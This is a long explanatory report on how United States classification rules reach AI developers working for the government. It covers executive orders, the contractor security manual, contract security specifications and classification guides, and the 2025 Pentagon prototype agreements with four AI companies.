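# How frontier AI work done for the United States government becomes classified

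## How United States classification reaches private companies

The United States classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret when an official judges that its release could damage national security. Government employees produce much of this information, but companies working under defense and intelligence contracts produce it too. The rules that have long applied to firms building aircraft and satellites now also apply to some of the work of AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

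A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and together with the code they are enough to run it. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data for a particular use, which changes the weights. Neither term appears in the classification rules, so anyone applying the rules to a model has to reason from language about "information" and "documents".

Presidents, rather than Congress, have written most of the classification rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* lists twenty executive orders on classification from 1940 to 2009, beginning with one that Franklin Roosevelt signed in March 1940. Congress has added narrower statutes, including criminal penalties for disclosing classified information about codes and cryptography. The last order listed, Executive Order 13526, sets out the present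 system. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, issues the directives for carrying it out.

Part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the operating manual for contractors who handle classified information, matters as much to companies as the order does. Both the order and the manual were still in force in December 2026, judging by their continued use rather than any formal notice. The government's online edition of the regulation, current to late July 2026, cites the order as part of the regulation's legal authority. In early December, ISOO's website carried recent decisions on secrecy appeals that apply the order by section number. In November, the law firm Bradley advised clients in *Unclassified Defense Contractors* that a proposed new rule on foreign ownership would leave the manual's existing obligations in place.

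### The four conditions

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) defines the three levels by the harm that disclosure could reasonably cause: damage to the national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. An official who has significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one. The official must also set a date or event for declassification, normally within ten years and at most 25 years away. Longer periods are allowed for the identities of human sources and for key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

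Very few people may decide to classify information in the first place. The power belongs to the president and vice president, to agency heads and others whom the president designates, and to government officials to whom they have delegated it in writing. Under the order, each of these people is an original classification authority. No company employee can be one, regardless of seniority or clearances.

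Even an official with this authority may classify something only if four conditions in section 1.1 of the order all hold:

1. An original classification authority is making the decision.
2. The information has a tie to the federal government: it is "owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control of" that government.
3. The information falls into at least one of eight subject categories in section 1.4.
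4. The official determines that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage the national security, and is able to identify or describe the damage.

The subject categories would rarely stop an official who wanted to classify work on advanced AI. They include military plans and weapons systems, intelligence methods and cryptology, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems relating to national security, and "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security". The requirement to show damage is only slightly stricter. ISOO's *Classified National Security Information* (2010), the directive that implements the order, does not require the official to write down the damage when making the decision. The official must be able to support the decision in writing only if someone later challenges it or demands access. The order forbids classification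 where there is significant doubt about the need for it, but this rule creates no right that a court can enforce.

For a private company, the condition that matters most is the government's interest in the information. The order lists this condition in section 1.1 and repeats it in the definition of "information", which covers knowledge in any physical form provided that the government owns it, produced it, had it produced or controls it. Under this definition, the order cannot apply to what a company learns with its own money, for its own purposes, and keeps to itself, no matter how dangerous it would be in the wrong hands.

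The order does not define "owned" or "produced for", and the boundary between private and government information depends on both. An agency that takes title to a report owns it. An agency that only buys a license to use a commercial model would not, on an ordinary reading, own what the developer knows about how it built the model. "Produced for" is broader because it covers work done on the government's behalf, whoever holds title afterwards. Suppose an AI company measures how much its newest model helps a person attack an electrical grid. If the company runs the test to decide whether to release the model, it has produced the result for itself. If an agency commissions the test, an official may classify the result, even if the same staff run the same prompts and get the same number.

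ISOO's directive defines "control" narrowly, as the authority of the agency that originates information, or of its successor, to regulate access to it. Regulating a company therefore does not by itself give an agency control over findings the company originated. A contract can give it that control, because the order counts records that a contractor creates or maintains as government records if the contract's terms put them under the agency's control.

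The order also prohibits officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, prevent embarrassment, restrain competition, or delay the release of information that does not need protection. A separate clause bars them from classifying "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security". Scientists tend to cite this clause as a protection against classification, and it does protect some work. It applies even where the government paid for the research and therefore has the interest that the second condition requires. A federally funded study of why neural networks generalize from their training data seems like a good candidate for this protection.

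But the order defines neither "basic" nor "clearly related", and the official who wants to classify the work is the first to apply both tests. Much of what AI companies do is engineering, which is hard to call basic research. An official could also argue that any large advance in general AI capability is related to national security, and that argument has become easier to make as models have improved. The clause therefore offers the least protection to the research that agencies care most about. A company that wants certainty is better off keeping the government out of the work altogether, so that the question of basic research never comes up.

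### Original and derivative classification

An official's decision under section 1.1 is original classification, the first determination that a piece of information needs protection. Nearly everything a contractor does with classification markings is derivative classification. Under *§ 117.13 Classification* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a contractor's employees classify derivatively when they build classified information into something new, reword it, or "generate in new form" its content. They must then give the new material the markings that apply to the source.

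An employee who does this applies an official's earlier judgment about national security rather than making a new one. The employee finds that judgment in either a properly marked source document or a classification guide, which lists the facts about a program that are classified, at what level and for how long. The contract's security specification identifies the guides that apply to the company. For example, an engineer at an AI company might receive a Secret description of how analysts rank intercepted messages, then write a test set to see whether a model can do the same job. If the questions reveal the ranking method, the test set is Secret from the moment the engineer writes it, even if nobody in government has read it or knows it exists.

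An employee who classifies a document derivatively puts their name and position on its face, along with the source of the classification and a date for declassification. If there are several sources, the employee uses the latest declassification date among them. These employees must take training at least once every two years. If only a small part of a document is classified, they should where possible put that part in a separate addendum so that the rest can circulate freely. Copying a classified document does not count as derivative classification, because the copy has the same status as the original.

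This clearly applies to a report about a model, but how it applies to the model itself is much less clear. The order defines a document as any recorded information, whatever the medium, and a file of weights produced for the government would fit that description. Whether weights "generate in new form" their training data is a separate question. A model may reproduce passages of that data word for word or hold only a faint statistical trace of them, and the definition has no threshold for distinguishing these cases. The ISOO (2026) notice on using classified information with AI systems covers how agencies should handle such information and is written for agencies, not model developers.

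Under the order, unclassified facts can also become classified when they are compiled, if the compilation reveals an association or relationship that meets the standards for classification and that the separate items do not reveal. If a classification guide already covers the combination, an employee who marks it is classifying derivatively. If the combination reveals something new, under ISOO's directive the question goes to an original classification authority. This rule could apply to a company that assembles a training set for an agency from public records, even if the company has never handled a classified document. The government must still have an interest in the compilation, so one that the company made for itself is no more open to classification than its parts.

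When classified material appears in the press or online, a contractor must keep protecting it until the contracting agency formally advises otherwise, and must notify the agency that supervises its security if an employee downloads it. These duties are poorly suited to the automated crawls of the public web that AI developers use to gather text. A crawl can pick up leaked cables without any employee choosing them, and section 117.13 does not address that case.

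### Controlled unclassified information

The government also restricts a much larger body of material that it does not classify at any of the three levels. Controlled unclassified information is information that the government creates or possesses, or that a company creates or possesses on its behalf, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to safeguard. Executive Order 13556 and a dedicated part of the Code of Federal Regulations cover it. The regulations apply to companies indirectly, through the agreements they sign. A company can receive the material without a facility clearance, which is the government's finding that a firm may have access to classified information.

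The two regimes do share one boundary. The definition of controlled unclassified information excludes material that a private organization keeps in its own systems, unless the material came from an agency or was created or held for one. An AI company's internal research notes are outside both regimes for the same reason. Once the company works on an agency's behalf, its results may fall under either regime, and an unclassified contract does not guarantee that the company can publish them.

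The legal news site Mondaq reports in *New ISOO Guidance Directs Federal Agencies To Provide More CUI Guidance* that contractors often struggle to work out what information is controlled, and that requirements vary from one program to the next. The government tried to fix this in two ways in 2026. In September, an ISOO (2026) notice told agencies to give prime contractors, for every contract involving controlled information, a list of the controlled material the government is supplying and a process for identifying controlled material the contractor develops. The process is more useful to an AI company, since the company would usually produce evaluation results and fine-tuning data itself. The government also proposed a change to federal contracting rules. According to the law firm Skadden in *Big Changes Coming for Government Contractors* (2026), the change would require agencies to state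 on a standard form when a contract involves controlled information, and would give contractors 72 hours to report a cybersecurity incident affecting that information or the discovery of material they believe lacks the proper marking.

### The National Industrial Security Program

Executive orders on secrecy are addressed mainly to government agencies. Classification reaches companies through the National Industrial Security Program, which was established by Executive Order 12829 and sets the same rules for all contractors who handle classified information. Those rules are in the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), part of the Code of Federal Regulations.

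Five agencies run the program: the Department of Defense (which the administration now calls the Department of War), the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security. Each oversees security for its own contractors and for those it supervises on behalf of other agencies. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency does much of the daily work. It administers the program for the Pentagon and 35 other agencies, according to Mondaq's *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities For Cleared Contractors*. At a March 2026 meeting of the program's advisory committee, an official from that agency said the program had about 4,550 active classified computer systems (minutes in NISPPAC, 2026). Industry members at the meeting were still preparing proposals for an overhaul called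 "NISP 2.0".

The manual defines a "classified contract" as any contract, license, agreement or grant whose performance requires the company to have access to classified information, even if the contract itself is entirely public. The word "agreement" matters for AI because the Pentagon has bought some of its AI work through prototype agreements that are exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. The manual still applies to those agreements if the work requires access to classified information. It also covers bidding and negotiation, so a company that receives a classified briefing and then loses the competition must still protect what it heard.

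### Information a company originates outside a classified contract

Companies with classified contracts also do other work, which for most AI developers is nearly all of the business. Paragraph (f) of section 117.13 covers unsolicited proposals and other information that a contractor originates outside the performance of a classified contract. A "contractor" here is an organization that one of the five agencies has found eligible for access to classified information, so the paragraph does not apply to a company that never sought a clearance.

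A contractor that believes its new information may deserve classification must protect it immediately at the appropriate level, mark it as awaiting a determination, and submit it to the agency with an interest in the subject. The contractor may mark the information as proprietary, unless it drew on government material or on something the company had already delivered to the government. Because the duty begins when the company believes the information "may or should be classified", a cautious legal department could restrict a result for weeks before learning that it was never eligible.

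Information must meet two requirements to be eligible for classification. It must incorporate classified information that the contractor had earlier been given access to. The government must also own it at least in part, have produced it or had it produced, or control it. The paragraph makes one exception, for Restricted Data, the nuclear information that is secret by statute even when a private party generates it.

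The executive order does not require prior access. Section 1.3(e) covers the same situation, in which a contractor, licensee or grantee without classification authority originates information that it believes requires classification. The originator must protect the information and promptly send it to the agency with an interest in the subject and the authority to classify the information, which has 30 days to decide. The agency applies the four conditions, none of which depends on whether the originator had ever seen classified information.

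The difference does not matter for wholly private research. A cleared AI company might, for example, use its own money and no classified information to develop a better method for spotting camouflaged vehicles in satellite images. The method would be ineligible for classification under either text, because the government would lack the kind of interest in the work that the order requires. If an unclassified grant had paid for part of the research and given an agency part ownership of the results, an official relying on the order could classify the method, provided its disclosure would cause damage. The method would still be ineligible under the regulation, because it incorporates nothing classified.

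The outcome of a dispute over such a case is uncertain. The regulation rests on the order's authority, and an agency could argue that a manual for contractors cannot take away a power the president has given its officials. The company could answer that the manual is the rule the government wrote for contractors in this position, and that it explicitly states what is "eligible for classification". The company has the stronger argument on the text of the regulation, but that would be of little help if the agency were also its main customer.

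The prior-access requirement also protects a company less as its government business grows. Under the rule, access belongs to the contractor, meaning the whole legal entity, and not to the employee who had the idea. If one team has read a classified study and another team, which has not, reaches the same conclusion from public sources, the company has had prior access. The remaining question is whether the second team's work "incorporates" the classified study. The word's natural meaning suggests that it does not, since nothing passed between the teams. But another clause of the same paragraph suggests the opposite, because it directs contractors to classify information that was "previously identified as classified" according to the appropriate guide, regardless of how they obtained it. The company would need to be able to prove where its second team's idea came from.

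## What happens in a classified contract, from award to close-out

Suppose an intelligence agency pays an AI company to adapt its language model to help analysts summarize reports and spot contradictions between them. The company trained the model with its own money and sells it to the public. The agency will supply several thousand Secret reports as training examples. The rules that would apply to such a contract are real.

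A contractor mostly cannot argue, as a company doing private research can, that the government has no interest in the results, because it is producing the work for an agency. How much of the work becomes secret depends on documents that the agency writes, and the contractor has its best chance of influencing them before it signs the contract.

### The security clause

Before the agency asks for bids, its contracting officer must work out whether the winner may need access to classified information. If so, the officer inserts a standard security clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.204-2 Security Requirements* (2021), into the solicitation and the contract. The clause applies only to the extent that the contract involves access to classified information. It requires the company to follow its security agreement with the government and the operating manual for contractors, including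 later revisions once it has notice of them. The company must also put similar terms into any subcontract that involves classified access. If the government changes the security requirements after award and this affects the company's costs, the company is entitled to an adjustment of the contract.

In a 2026 contract, this clause may appear under either of two numbers. The codified regulation still listed it as 52.204-2 in March, but by then an overhaul of the procurement rules had renumbered it 52.240-92 in interim text, published in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 40* (2026). The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) has required Pentagon contracting officers to use the revised part since February 1. A July update, the Department of War's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul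 Part 40* (2026), keeps that instruction in effect until the department rescinds it or the permanent rules incorporate it. The number may change again, because in June the government proposed permanent text that would call the clause 52.240-4, "Classified Information", according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026).

The old number, 52.204-2, also still appears in *§ 2004.30 Security classification requirements and guidance* in the online edition of the federal regulations (eCFR). This rule requires agencies to include the clause or an equivalent set of requirements in "contracts or agreements", and therefore covers prototype agreements too.

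Universities can get better terms than companies. The clause has an alternate version for research contracts that reimburse an educational institution's costs. If the government raises the classification and the university finds it impracticable to continue, it can notify the contracting officer. If the university and the officer have not found a solution after 15 days, the university may ask to end all or part of the contract, and the officer must do so as appropriate. The standard clause offers a company only the adjustment, so an AI developer that wants a way to end the contract if its work becomes more highly classified than expected has to negotiate one.

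### The contract security specification

The clause requires the company to protect classified information, and the contract security specification identifies that information. At the Pentagon, and at civilian agencies that rely on the Pentagon for industrial security, the specification is DD Form 254, which the contracting officer or an authorized representative approves. At the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the civilian government, GSAM's *504.471 Processing security requirements checklist (DD Form 254)* also lets contracting officers use a simpler document, a written notice of classification, for research or service contracts.

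Whatever its format, the specification must identify the classified elements in each phase of the work. It must give their classification level, the places where the company may use or store them, the guides that apply, and the officials who interpret the guidance. A company that receives a classified contract without a specification must tell the contracting agency and, if that fails, the agency that supervises its security.

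Under the Department of Defense's *Instructions for Completing DD Form 254* (2018), the agency begins the 18-item form with the clearance level the company needs and the highest level of material it will keep on its own premises. A company without a clearance cannot apply for one on its own. The agency must sponsor it, or a prime contractor must do so for a subcontract. The form then lists every place where people will handle classified information, and classified work may take place only there. If the form names only the company's Virginia office, an engineer in the San Francisco office may not open the Secret reports there, even if that office also has a clearance.

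Item 11 matters most to an AI developer because it determines what the company may do with classified material on its own premises. The agency can restrict the company to working at a government site or another contractor's facility, so nothing classified enters the company's buildings. It can let the company receive and store classified documents for reference only, or it can let the company receive, store and generate classified material. The company needs this last authorization to fine-tune at its own site. The authorization also gives the company a justification for processing classified information on its own computers, although a government authority still has to approve the systems.

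For agencies that choose this option, the instructions suggest wording that includes the sentence "All classified information received or generated is the property of the U.S. Government." Adopting this sentence removes most of the doubt about whether the government has the interest the executive order requires, at least for anything the agency's guide makes classified. A developer used to owning what it builds should look for this sentence, because it may be in a security attachment rather than in the contract's intellectual property terms.

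Another item requires the company to get the agency's approval before it releases almost any information about the contract, even if it is unclassified, with some exceptions set out in the operating manual. For example, an engineer who finds an unclassified quirk in the model while working on the contract cannot describe it in a conference paper without that approval.

The AI company must issue a separate DD Form 254 to any subcontractor whose staff would have access to the reports, such as a cloud provider that rents it computing. Because the reports contain intelligence information, the company also needs the agency's approval before it awards the subcontract.

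### What a classification guide contains

For details, the specification usually refers to one or more classification guides. Many guides are essentially tables with a row for each fact or type of information. Under ISOO's directive, a guide must identify its subject, the official responsible for the classification decisions, a contact for questions, and the date of issue or last review. For each element, it must give the classification level, the duration, and a brief reason that cites one of the subject categories in section 1.4 of the order, such as intelligence methods. A guide may also list unclassified elements. A commercial developer should ask for as many of those rows as it can get, since each one gives its staff a written basis for handling that information normally.

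The cover of the NSA's *Target Exploitation Classification Guide* (2012), which the news site The Intercept published in 2014, shows several of these features. It identifies the program, gives the guide's effective date, cites section 1.4 as the reason for classification and sets a duration of 25 years. The title is marked "(U)" because the program's name was unclassified, although much of the program was classified. A register of changes follows on the next page.

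Some programs have no classification guide of their own. The Department of Defense's *Information Operations (IO) Security Classification Guidance* (2005) covered a whole field of military activity, and staff were to cite it as the basis for derivative classification when no approved program guide gave specific instructions. For some items it gave a range of levels. General guidance like this helps, but a range leaves an engineer at a contractor to choose the level, and it is safer for the engineer to choose a higher one.

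Software often falls under classification guides that were not written for it. STIG Viewer's *Application Security and Development Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2025) reproduces a Pentagon security checklist for such cases. Under the checklist, if an application processes classified information and the guide is not specific to it, a reviewer should check whether the guide covers the application's sensitive data. This is probably routine for a database of ship positions. It is harder for a language model, because a reviewer can inspect the training files but cannot read the weights as a list of facts.

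Guides also go out of date. ISOO's directive requires each agency to review its guides at least once every five years, checking whether they still fit "current operational and technical circumstances". The first reviews were due by June 2012. An agency that reviewed its guides every five years from that deadline would have done so in June 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its next review would not be due until June 2027. It could therefore be in compliance in December 2026 with guides that nobody had checked against language models. Agencies must report the results of each review to ISOO and publish an unclassified version, unless the existence of the guide or program is itself classified. The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025), which advises the people who write guides, took effect in January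 2025 and replaced a manual from 2013.

### Six items from a hypothetical contract

The invented guide below is for the contract to adapt a language model for analysts. It is much shorter than a real one would be, and it has a row for weights, which is helpful and unusual.

| Element | Level | Reason | Declassification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact that the agency is adapting a commercial language model | Unclassified | None | None |
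| Reports that the agency supplies, and their contents | Secret | Intelligence sources and methods | Date on the report |
| Questions or topics that reveal what the agency is watching | Secret | Intelligence activities | 10 years |
| Weights trained on reports that the agency supplies | Secret | Intelligence sources and methods | 25 years |
| How often the adapted model fails on agency reports, and on which kinds | Secret | Vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems | 10 years |
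| General methods and software for training language models | Unclassified | None | None |

The base weights are unclassified. The company produced them for itself before the contract began, and the agency is only paying to use them. The guide's row on weights applies to weights trained on the agency's reports, which were not part of the base model's training data.

The engineers have to separate the classified prompts from the unclassified ones. An instruction to summarize a report in five sentences and list every date in it reveals nothing about the agency, so it is unclassified. An instruction to flag any mention of shipments through a particular port is Secret because it reveals that the agency is watching the port. The engineers should keep the two kinds in separate files from the beginning so that they can go on improving the unclassified prompts on ordinary computers.

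The test set contains 500 questions about the agency's reports, with the correct answers. It is Secret because the questions and answers repeat what the reports contain. The company could build its uncleared staff a second test set from newspaper articles. That set would be unclassified as long as the choice of articles did not reveal the agency's interests. Fifty articles about the same minor port, for example, would reveal as much as the Secret prompt does.

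The guide has a row that makes the tuned weights Secret, so the engineer who saves the file does not need to decide whether anyone could recover the reports from it, which is an unsettled technical question. Without that row, the sensible course would be to treat the file as Secret and ask the agency.

The error report is the item most likely to cause a dispute. Its tables of failure rates are clearly Secret. But suppose it also describes a general weakness in the model, which often confuses the date of a report with the date of the events described. The commercial model probably has the same weakness, and the company would like to fix it for all its customers. The guide covers failures on agency reports and does not exempt failures that also occur elsewhere, so on a plain reading the finding is Secret. The company could test for the same weakness using public documents, but it would then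 have to show that its commercial team had found the problem independently. It would do better to ask the agency to add a row to the guide stating that general weaknesses of the base model are unclassified.

The training code is unclassified under the row on general methods and software. A settings file that lists the reports by title or gives extra weight to certain topics is Secret. Programmers often keep such settings in the same folder as the code, which here could make the whole folder Secret.

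These answers depend heavily on the guide's wording. If the row on general methods instead covered "methods used to adapt the model for the agency" and made them Secret, the training code would be Secret too, as would any improvement that the engineers made and hoped to reuse. The agency alone is responsible for the guidance, but the Code of Federal Regulations lets contractors advise on the specification if the agency that supervises their security agrees. Most of what an AI company can do to limit the effect of a classified contract on its other products happens at this stage, when rows are still easy to change.

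### Marking the results

Once the work is under way, employees mark the documents they produce. Every derivatively classified document needs a name, source and date, and ISOO's directive also calls for a marking on each portion, which is usually a paragraph. A paragraph of the error report that contains failure rates begins with "(S)" for Secret, and a paragraph about the training software begins with "(U)" for Unclassified. The document takes the highest level of any portion in it. The portion markings let people extract the unclassified paragraphs later without reviewing everything again.

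A file of weights has no paragraphs to mark separately. When material can't be marked in the usual way, the directive requires the originator to give everyone who holds it written instructions for protecting it. The company would probably label the file and the storage device Secret and attach a notice citing the guide. Because no part of the weights can sensibly be marked "(U)", the whole file stays Secret, even though nearly everything in it may come from the unclassified base model.

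The adapted model's answers are also hard to mark. The directive requires markings on electronic output, such as the result of a database query, when users need to know its classification. Each marking must be traceable to the official who first made the classification decision. If an analyst gives the model one Secret report and asks for a summary, the summary can cite that report, but an answer that draws on what the model learned in training has no obvious source to cite. For classified information that nobody can mark properly, the directive requires a warning that it may not be used as a source for derivative classification, along with a contact for further guidance. An agency could put this warning on all of the model's output, but analysts would then have to find the original source before citing the output in their own classified reports.

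### Changes during the contract

Classification guidance can change quickly. The NSA revised its Target Exploitation guide the day after it took effect and again in April 2012. An agency must revise the contract's security specification, DD Form 254, as security requirements change, and under the Pentagon's instructions it reviews the classification requirements at least every two years. The revised form becomes part of the contract through a formal modification. Extending the contract for another year under an existing option does not require a new form.

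Suppose that, eight months into the contract, the agency decides that the company's script for cleaning up reports reveals how the agency formats intercepted messages. It adds such scripts to the guide as Secret. By then, an engineer may have copied the script into a code library shared by the company's commercial teams. The company must comply with the new guidance, so it would have to find the copies, remove them and work out who had seen them. The security clause gives the company grounds to claim the cost but no right to refuse the change, and the money may not adequately compensate the company if it has already built other products on that code.

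The company can also propose changes. ISOO's directive encourages users of a guide to tell its originator when they learn something suggesting the guide needs revision. On an AI contract, the company will often notice a problem first because its engineers know which files exist and what each reveals.

### Challenging a marking

If the company thinks a marking is wrong, it first raises the matter with the contracting agency. It can object that the information should not be classified, that the level is too high or too low, or that the agency's guidance is missing, improper or inadequate. An AI company might need the last objection most often, for instance if its guide did not mention model weights.

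If the agency does not fix the problem, the company makes a formal challenge in writing. The company must identify the issue, give its reasons and recommend a correction. Under ISOO's directive, which applies to anyone with authorized access to the information, a challenger need only question why information is or is not classified, or why it is classified at a certain level. A contractor should still meet the fuller requirement, since it comes from the rules written for contractors.

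Suppose the company files a formal challenge on March 1, asking the agency to declassify the finding that the model confuses dates. Under the directive, the agency has 60 days to reply or to acknowledge the challenge and say when it will reply. If the company has no written answer by April 30, it asks for help from the agency that supervises its security. If it still has no response by June 29, 120 days after filing, it may appeal through ISOO to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a group of senior officials from several agencies. It may also appeal if the agency refuses to declassify the finding.

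The company must protect the finding throughout this period, at the higher of the assigned and proposed levels if it and the agency disagree. So even a company that is sure it will win cannot give the finding to its commercial engineers in March. The wait could exceed four months, which is already long for a bug fix, because the deadlines limit only how long the company must wait before it can appeal. The agency may also decline to process a challenge to information that was challenged within the past two years, but it must then tell the company about any right to appeal.

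The government may not punish a contractor for bringing a challenge, and a company that believes it has been punished can report it to ISOO. The rule probably helps against open retaliation, such as an agency canceling a contract and citing the challenge. It would be much harder to prove that an agency chose another developer for its next project because the first had been difficult.

### Close-out

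When the contract ends, the company must return everything the government provided and hand over everything it was due to deliver. In the hypothetical contract, this includes the Secret reports and the tuned weights, as well as the test set and the error report if the contract listed them as deliverables. Fine-tuning also tends to leave backups, logs and intermediate copies of the weights saved every few hours. These may not be deliverables, but under the Pentagon's suggested wording for DD Form 254, all classified information generated under the contract is government property, and the company must ask what to do with it. The company keeps the base weights and the general training code unless other terms of the contract require their delivery.

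The company may keep copies of government material for two years after completion unless the agency tells it not to. The specification remains in effect during those two years, so the same limits on storage and access apply. To keep the copies for longer, the company must formally request permission. If the agency agrees that the company still needs them, it issues a final DD Form 254 with a new retention period and disposal instructions, or gives permission in a separate letter. The corresponding rule for agencies, section 2004.30 in the eCFR, does not include an automatic two-year period. Under that rule, the agency decides whether a company may keep classified information after the contract ends and authorizes this in writing, so a cautious company would ask for written permission even for the first two years.

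A company can keep classified material more easily if the agency hires it to continue the work, because the DD Form 254 for the follow-on contract can authorize it to transfer the material from the old contract to the new one. A developer that maintains and updates a model for analysts could keep the tuned weights this way through several contracts.

The end of the contract does not declassify anything. If the company still has the error report when its ten-year declassification date arrives, it must ask the agency before removing the markings, even if the report carries an instruction for automatic declassification. If the agency confirms that the information is no longer classified, the company still needs separate approval to publish it.

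## The 2025 prototype agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to build prototypes for military use. The public could read almost none of the agreements' terms for more than a year. The news site The Intercept then sued under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published on September 8, 2026, quotes some of the main provisions.

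The papers include the original agreements and later amendments, and the government redacted many of them heavily. They show fairly clearly which tasks the companies took on and what information the two sides planned to exchange, but are much less clear about which results the Pentagon would treat as classified. Readers have to infer that from the tasks and the general rules.

### The awards and the money

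OpenAI's agreement started on June 16, 2025, according to the contract database HigherGov's entry for agreement *HQ08832590012*, though The Intercept dates all four agreements to July. Breaking Defense (2025) reported on the award in June and quoted an official who promised partnerships with other AI companies "in the coming weeks". On July 14, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards to all four companies. HigherGov's entries for Anthropic (*HQ08832590014*) and xAI (*HQ08832590015*) both give a start date of July 15. xAI signed through a company called AIQ Phase LLC. The Google award went to Google Public Sector, according to the notice in EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025).

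Each notice lists a value of $200 million, which is the most the Pentagon may spend on the agreement. At the start, the Pentagon obligated, or legally committed to pay, $1,999,998 to each company from its budget for research, development, test and evaluation. That came to about $8 million for the four companies, out of a possible $800 million. By the end of March 2026, the Pentagon had extended OpenAI's agreement by a year, to June 2027, and HigherGov listed the award as one dollar higher, at $1,999,999.

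The award notices describe these as fixed-amount prototype agreements. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* described them as indefinite-quantity contracts, which follow different rules and let an agency order work as it needs it.

Descriptions of the work range from office administration to combat. OpenAI expected to help the department improve how service members and their families get health care, make better use of program and acquisition data, and defend against cyberattacks. The official who spoke to Breaking Defense said OpenAI would "prototype agentic workflows", in which AI agents complete tasks with limited supervision. The notices describe work in "warfighting and enterprise domains", and the agreements call for prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". A tool that compares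 courses of action for a commander will probably produce something that an official could classify, while one that helps a soldier's family book a clinic appointment rarely will. There is no public breakdown of how much of the $200 million would go to each kind of tool.

### How a prototype agreement differs from an ordinary contract

A prototype agreement is a type of "other transaction", which federal law separates from procurement contracts, grants and cooperative agreements. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes it as a flexible but legally binding way to fund research and prototypes without all the regulations that cover traditional contracts. The Federal Acquisition Regulation sets standard clauses for procurement contracts on matters such as accounting, intellectual property and disputes. In a prototype agreement, the two sides negotiate these terms, and a standard clause usually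 applies only if they include it.

Congress limits when the Pentagon may use prototype agreements. The Pentagon may use them, for example, when a company outside the traditional defense industry takes a significant part in the project, or when the participants pay at least a third of the cost from private money. The HigherGov entries for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI list the first condition and report no private funding. They also list the agreements as exempt from the government's cost accounting standards, which prescribe how large defense contractors track and allocate their costs. An AI developer that sells mostly to the public would have little other reason to build such an accounting system. These exemptions are part of a longer effort to attract technology firms. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* recounts how several administrations tried, with mixed results, to get developers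 of emerging technologies to bid on Pentagon contracts.

None of this exempts a company from the industrial security rules, because those rules rest on executive orders about secrecy, not on procurement law. They apply to any agreement that requires access to classified information to perform. Section 2004.30 in the eCFR requires the agency to attach a contract security specification "or equivalent guidance", along with the security clause or its equivalent. If the solicitation itself requires access to classified information, the agency must include the same documents there.

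Because the rule accepts equivalents, the security terms of a prototype agreement may not have the usual clause number, and the guidance may not be on the Pentagon's standard form. The content should still be much the same as in an ordinary contract. It must identify any special access the work requires, any limits on sending classified information outside the company, and what the company is allowed to disclose about the agreement.

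The rules can start to apply partway through the work. Suppose a company spends six months building a scheduling assistant from unclassified data, which requires no classification guidance. If the Pentagon then wants the company's engineers to hear a Secret briefing on why one command's supply flights keep running late, the company needs a facility clearance, the engineers need personal clearances, and the agency has to supply a specification. The briefing alone does not make the earlier code classified, but code the engineers write afterwards might be classified if it reflects what they heard.

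### Information moving in both directions

All four agreements have an "information sharing" provision, much of which has little to do with delivering software. The Pentagon could give the companies test datasets for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and information about its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would comment on those plans and brief officials on their models' performance, current and likely applications, and where the technology was heading. Google's agreement put this more broadly, as a duty to "inform DOD and CDAO strategy on frontier AI and AI".

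The companies also agreed to take part in tabletop exercises, in which their engineers and policy staff would work through simulated scenarios with Pentagon personnel. Google was to lead several seminars on the responsible use of AI and brief officials on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries".

The Intercept reports that the briefings on adversaries would take place in both unclassified and classified settings. This is the best public evidence that access to classified information was expected under the original agreements, not only under the February 2026 amendment that put OpenAI's models on classified networks. A Google employee who discusses a foreign military's use of AI in a classified session will almost certainly hear classified information, even as the main speaker. At least that part of Google's agreement should therefore have come with security requirements and classification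 guidance.

It is less clear how much classified information the Pentagon meant to share in its own briefings to the companies. An official could give a useful talk on military logistics from published material. But under the agreements, briefings on missions and threats were meant "to inform development / release of technologies", which suggests the Pentagon wanted to influence what the companies built and when they released it. Such briefings would often be more persuasive if they included intelligence.

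### Security terms and redactions

The Intercept quotes or describes no security article, contract security specification or named classification guide from the agreements. The agreements may still contain them. A specification is usually a separate attachment, so it may not have been among the released papers, and the government may have redacted any security terms that were. For now, nobody outside the agreements can say which parts of the work the Pentagon declared classified, or whether its guidance mentioned model weights.

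The redactions are limited evidence of classification because, according to The Intercept, the government withheld text for corporate confidentiality as well as military secrecy. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold properly classified information, and a separate exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from a company.

Text withheld only as confidential business information, such as the price of a service or a feature planned for a future model, is not classified. The company could usually disclose it to a customer or a journalist, unless the agreement restricted what it could release. Text withheld for military secrecy could be classified, but other statutes also allow the Pentagon to withhold some unclassified information, including certain technical data subject to export controls. A reader could tell whether a passage was classified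 only from the exemption cited beside it or a classification marking on it.

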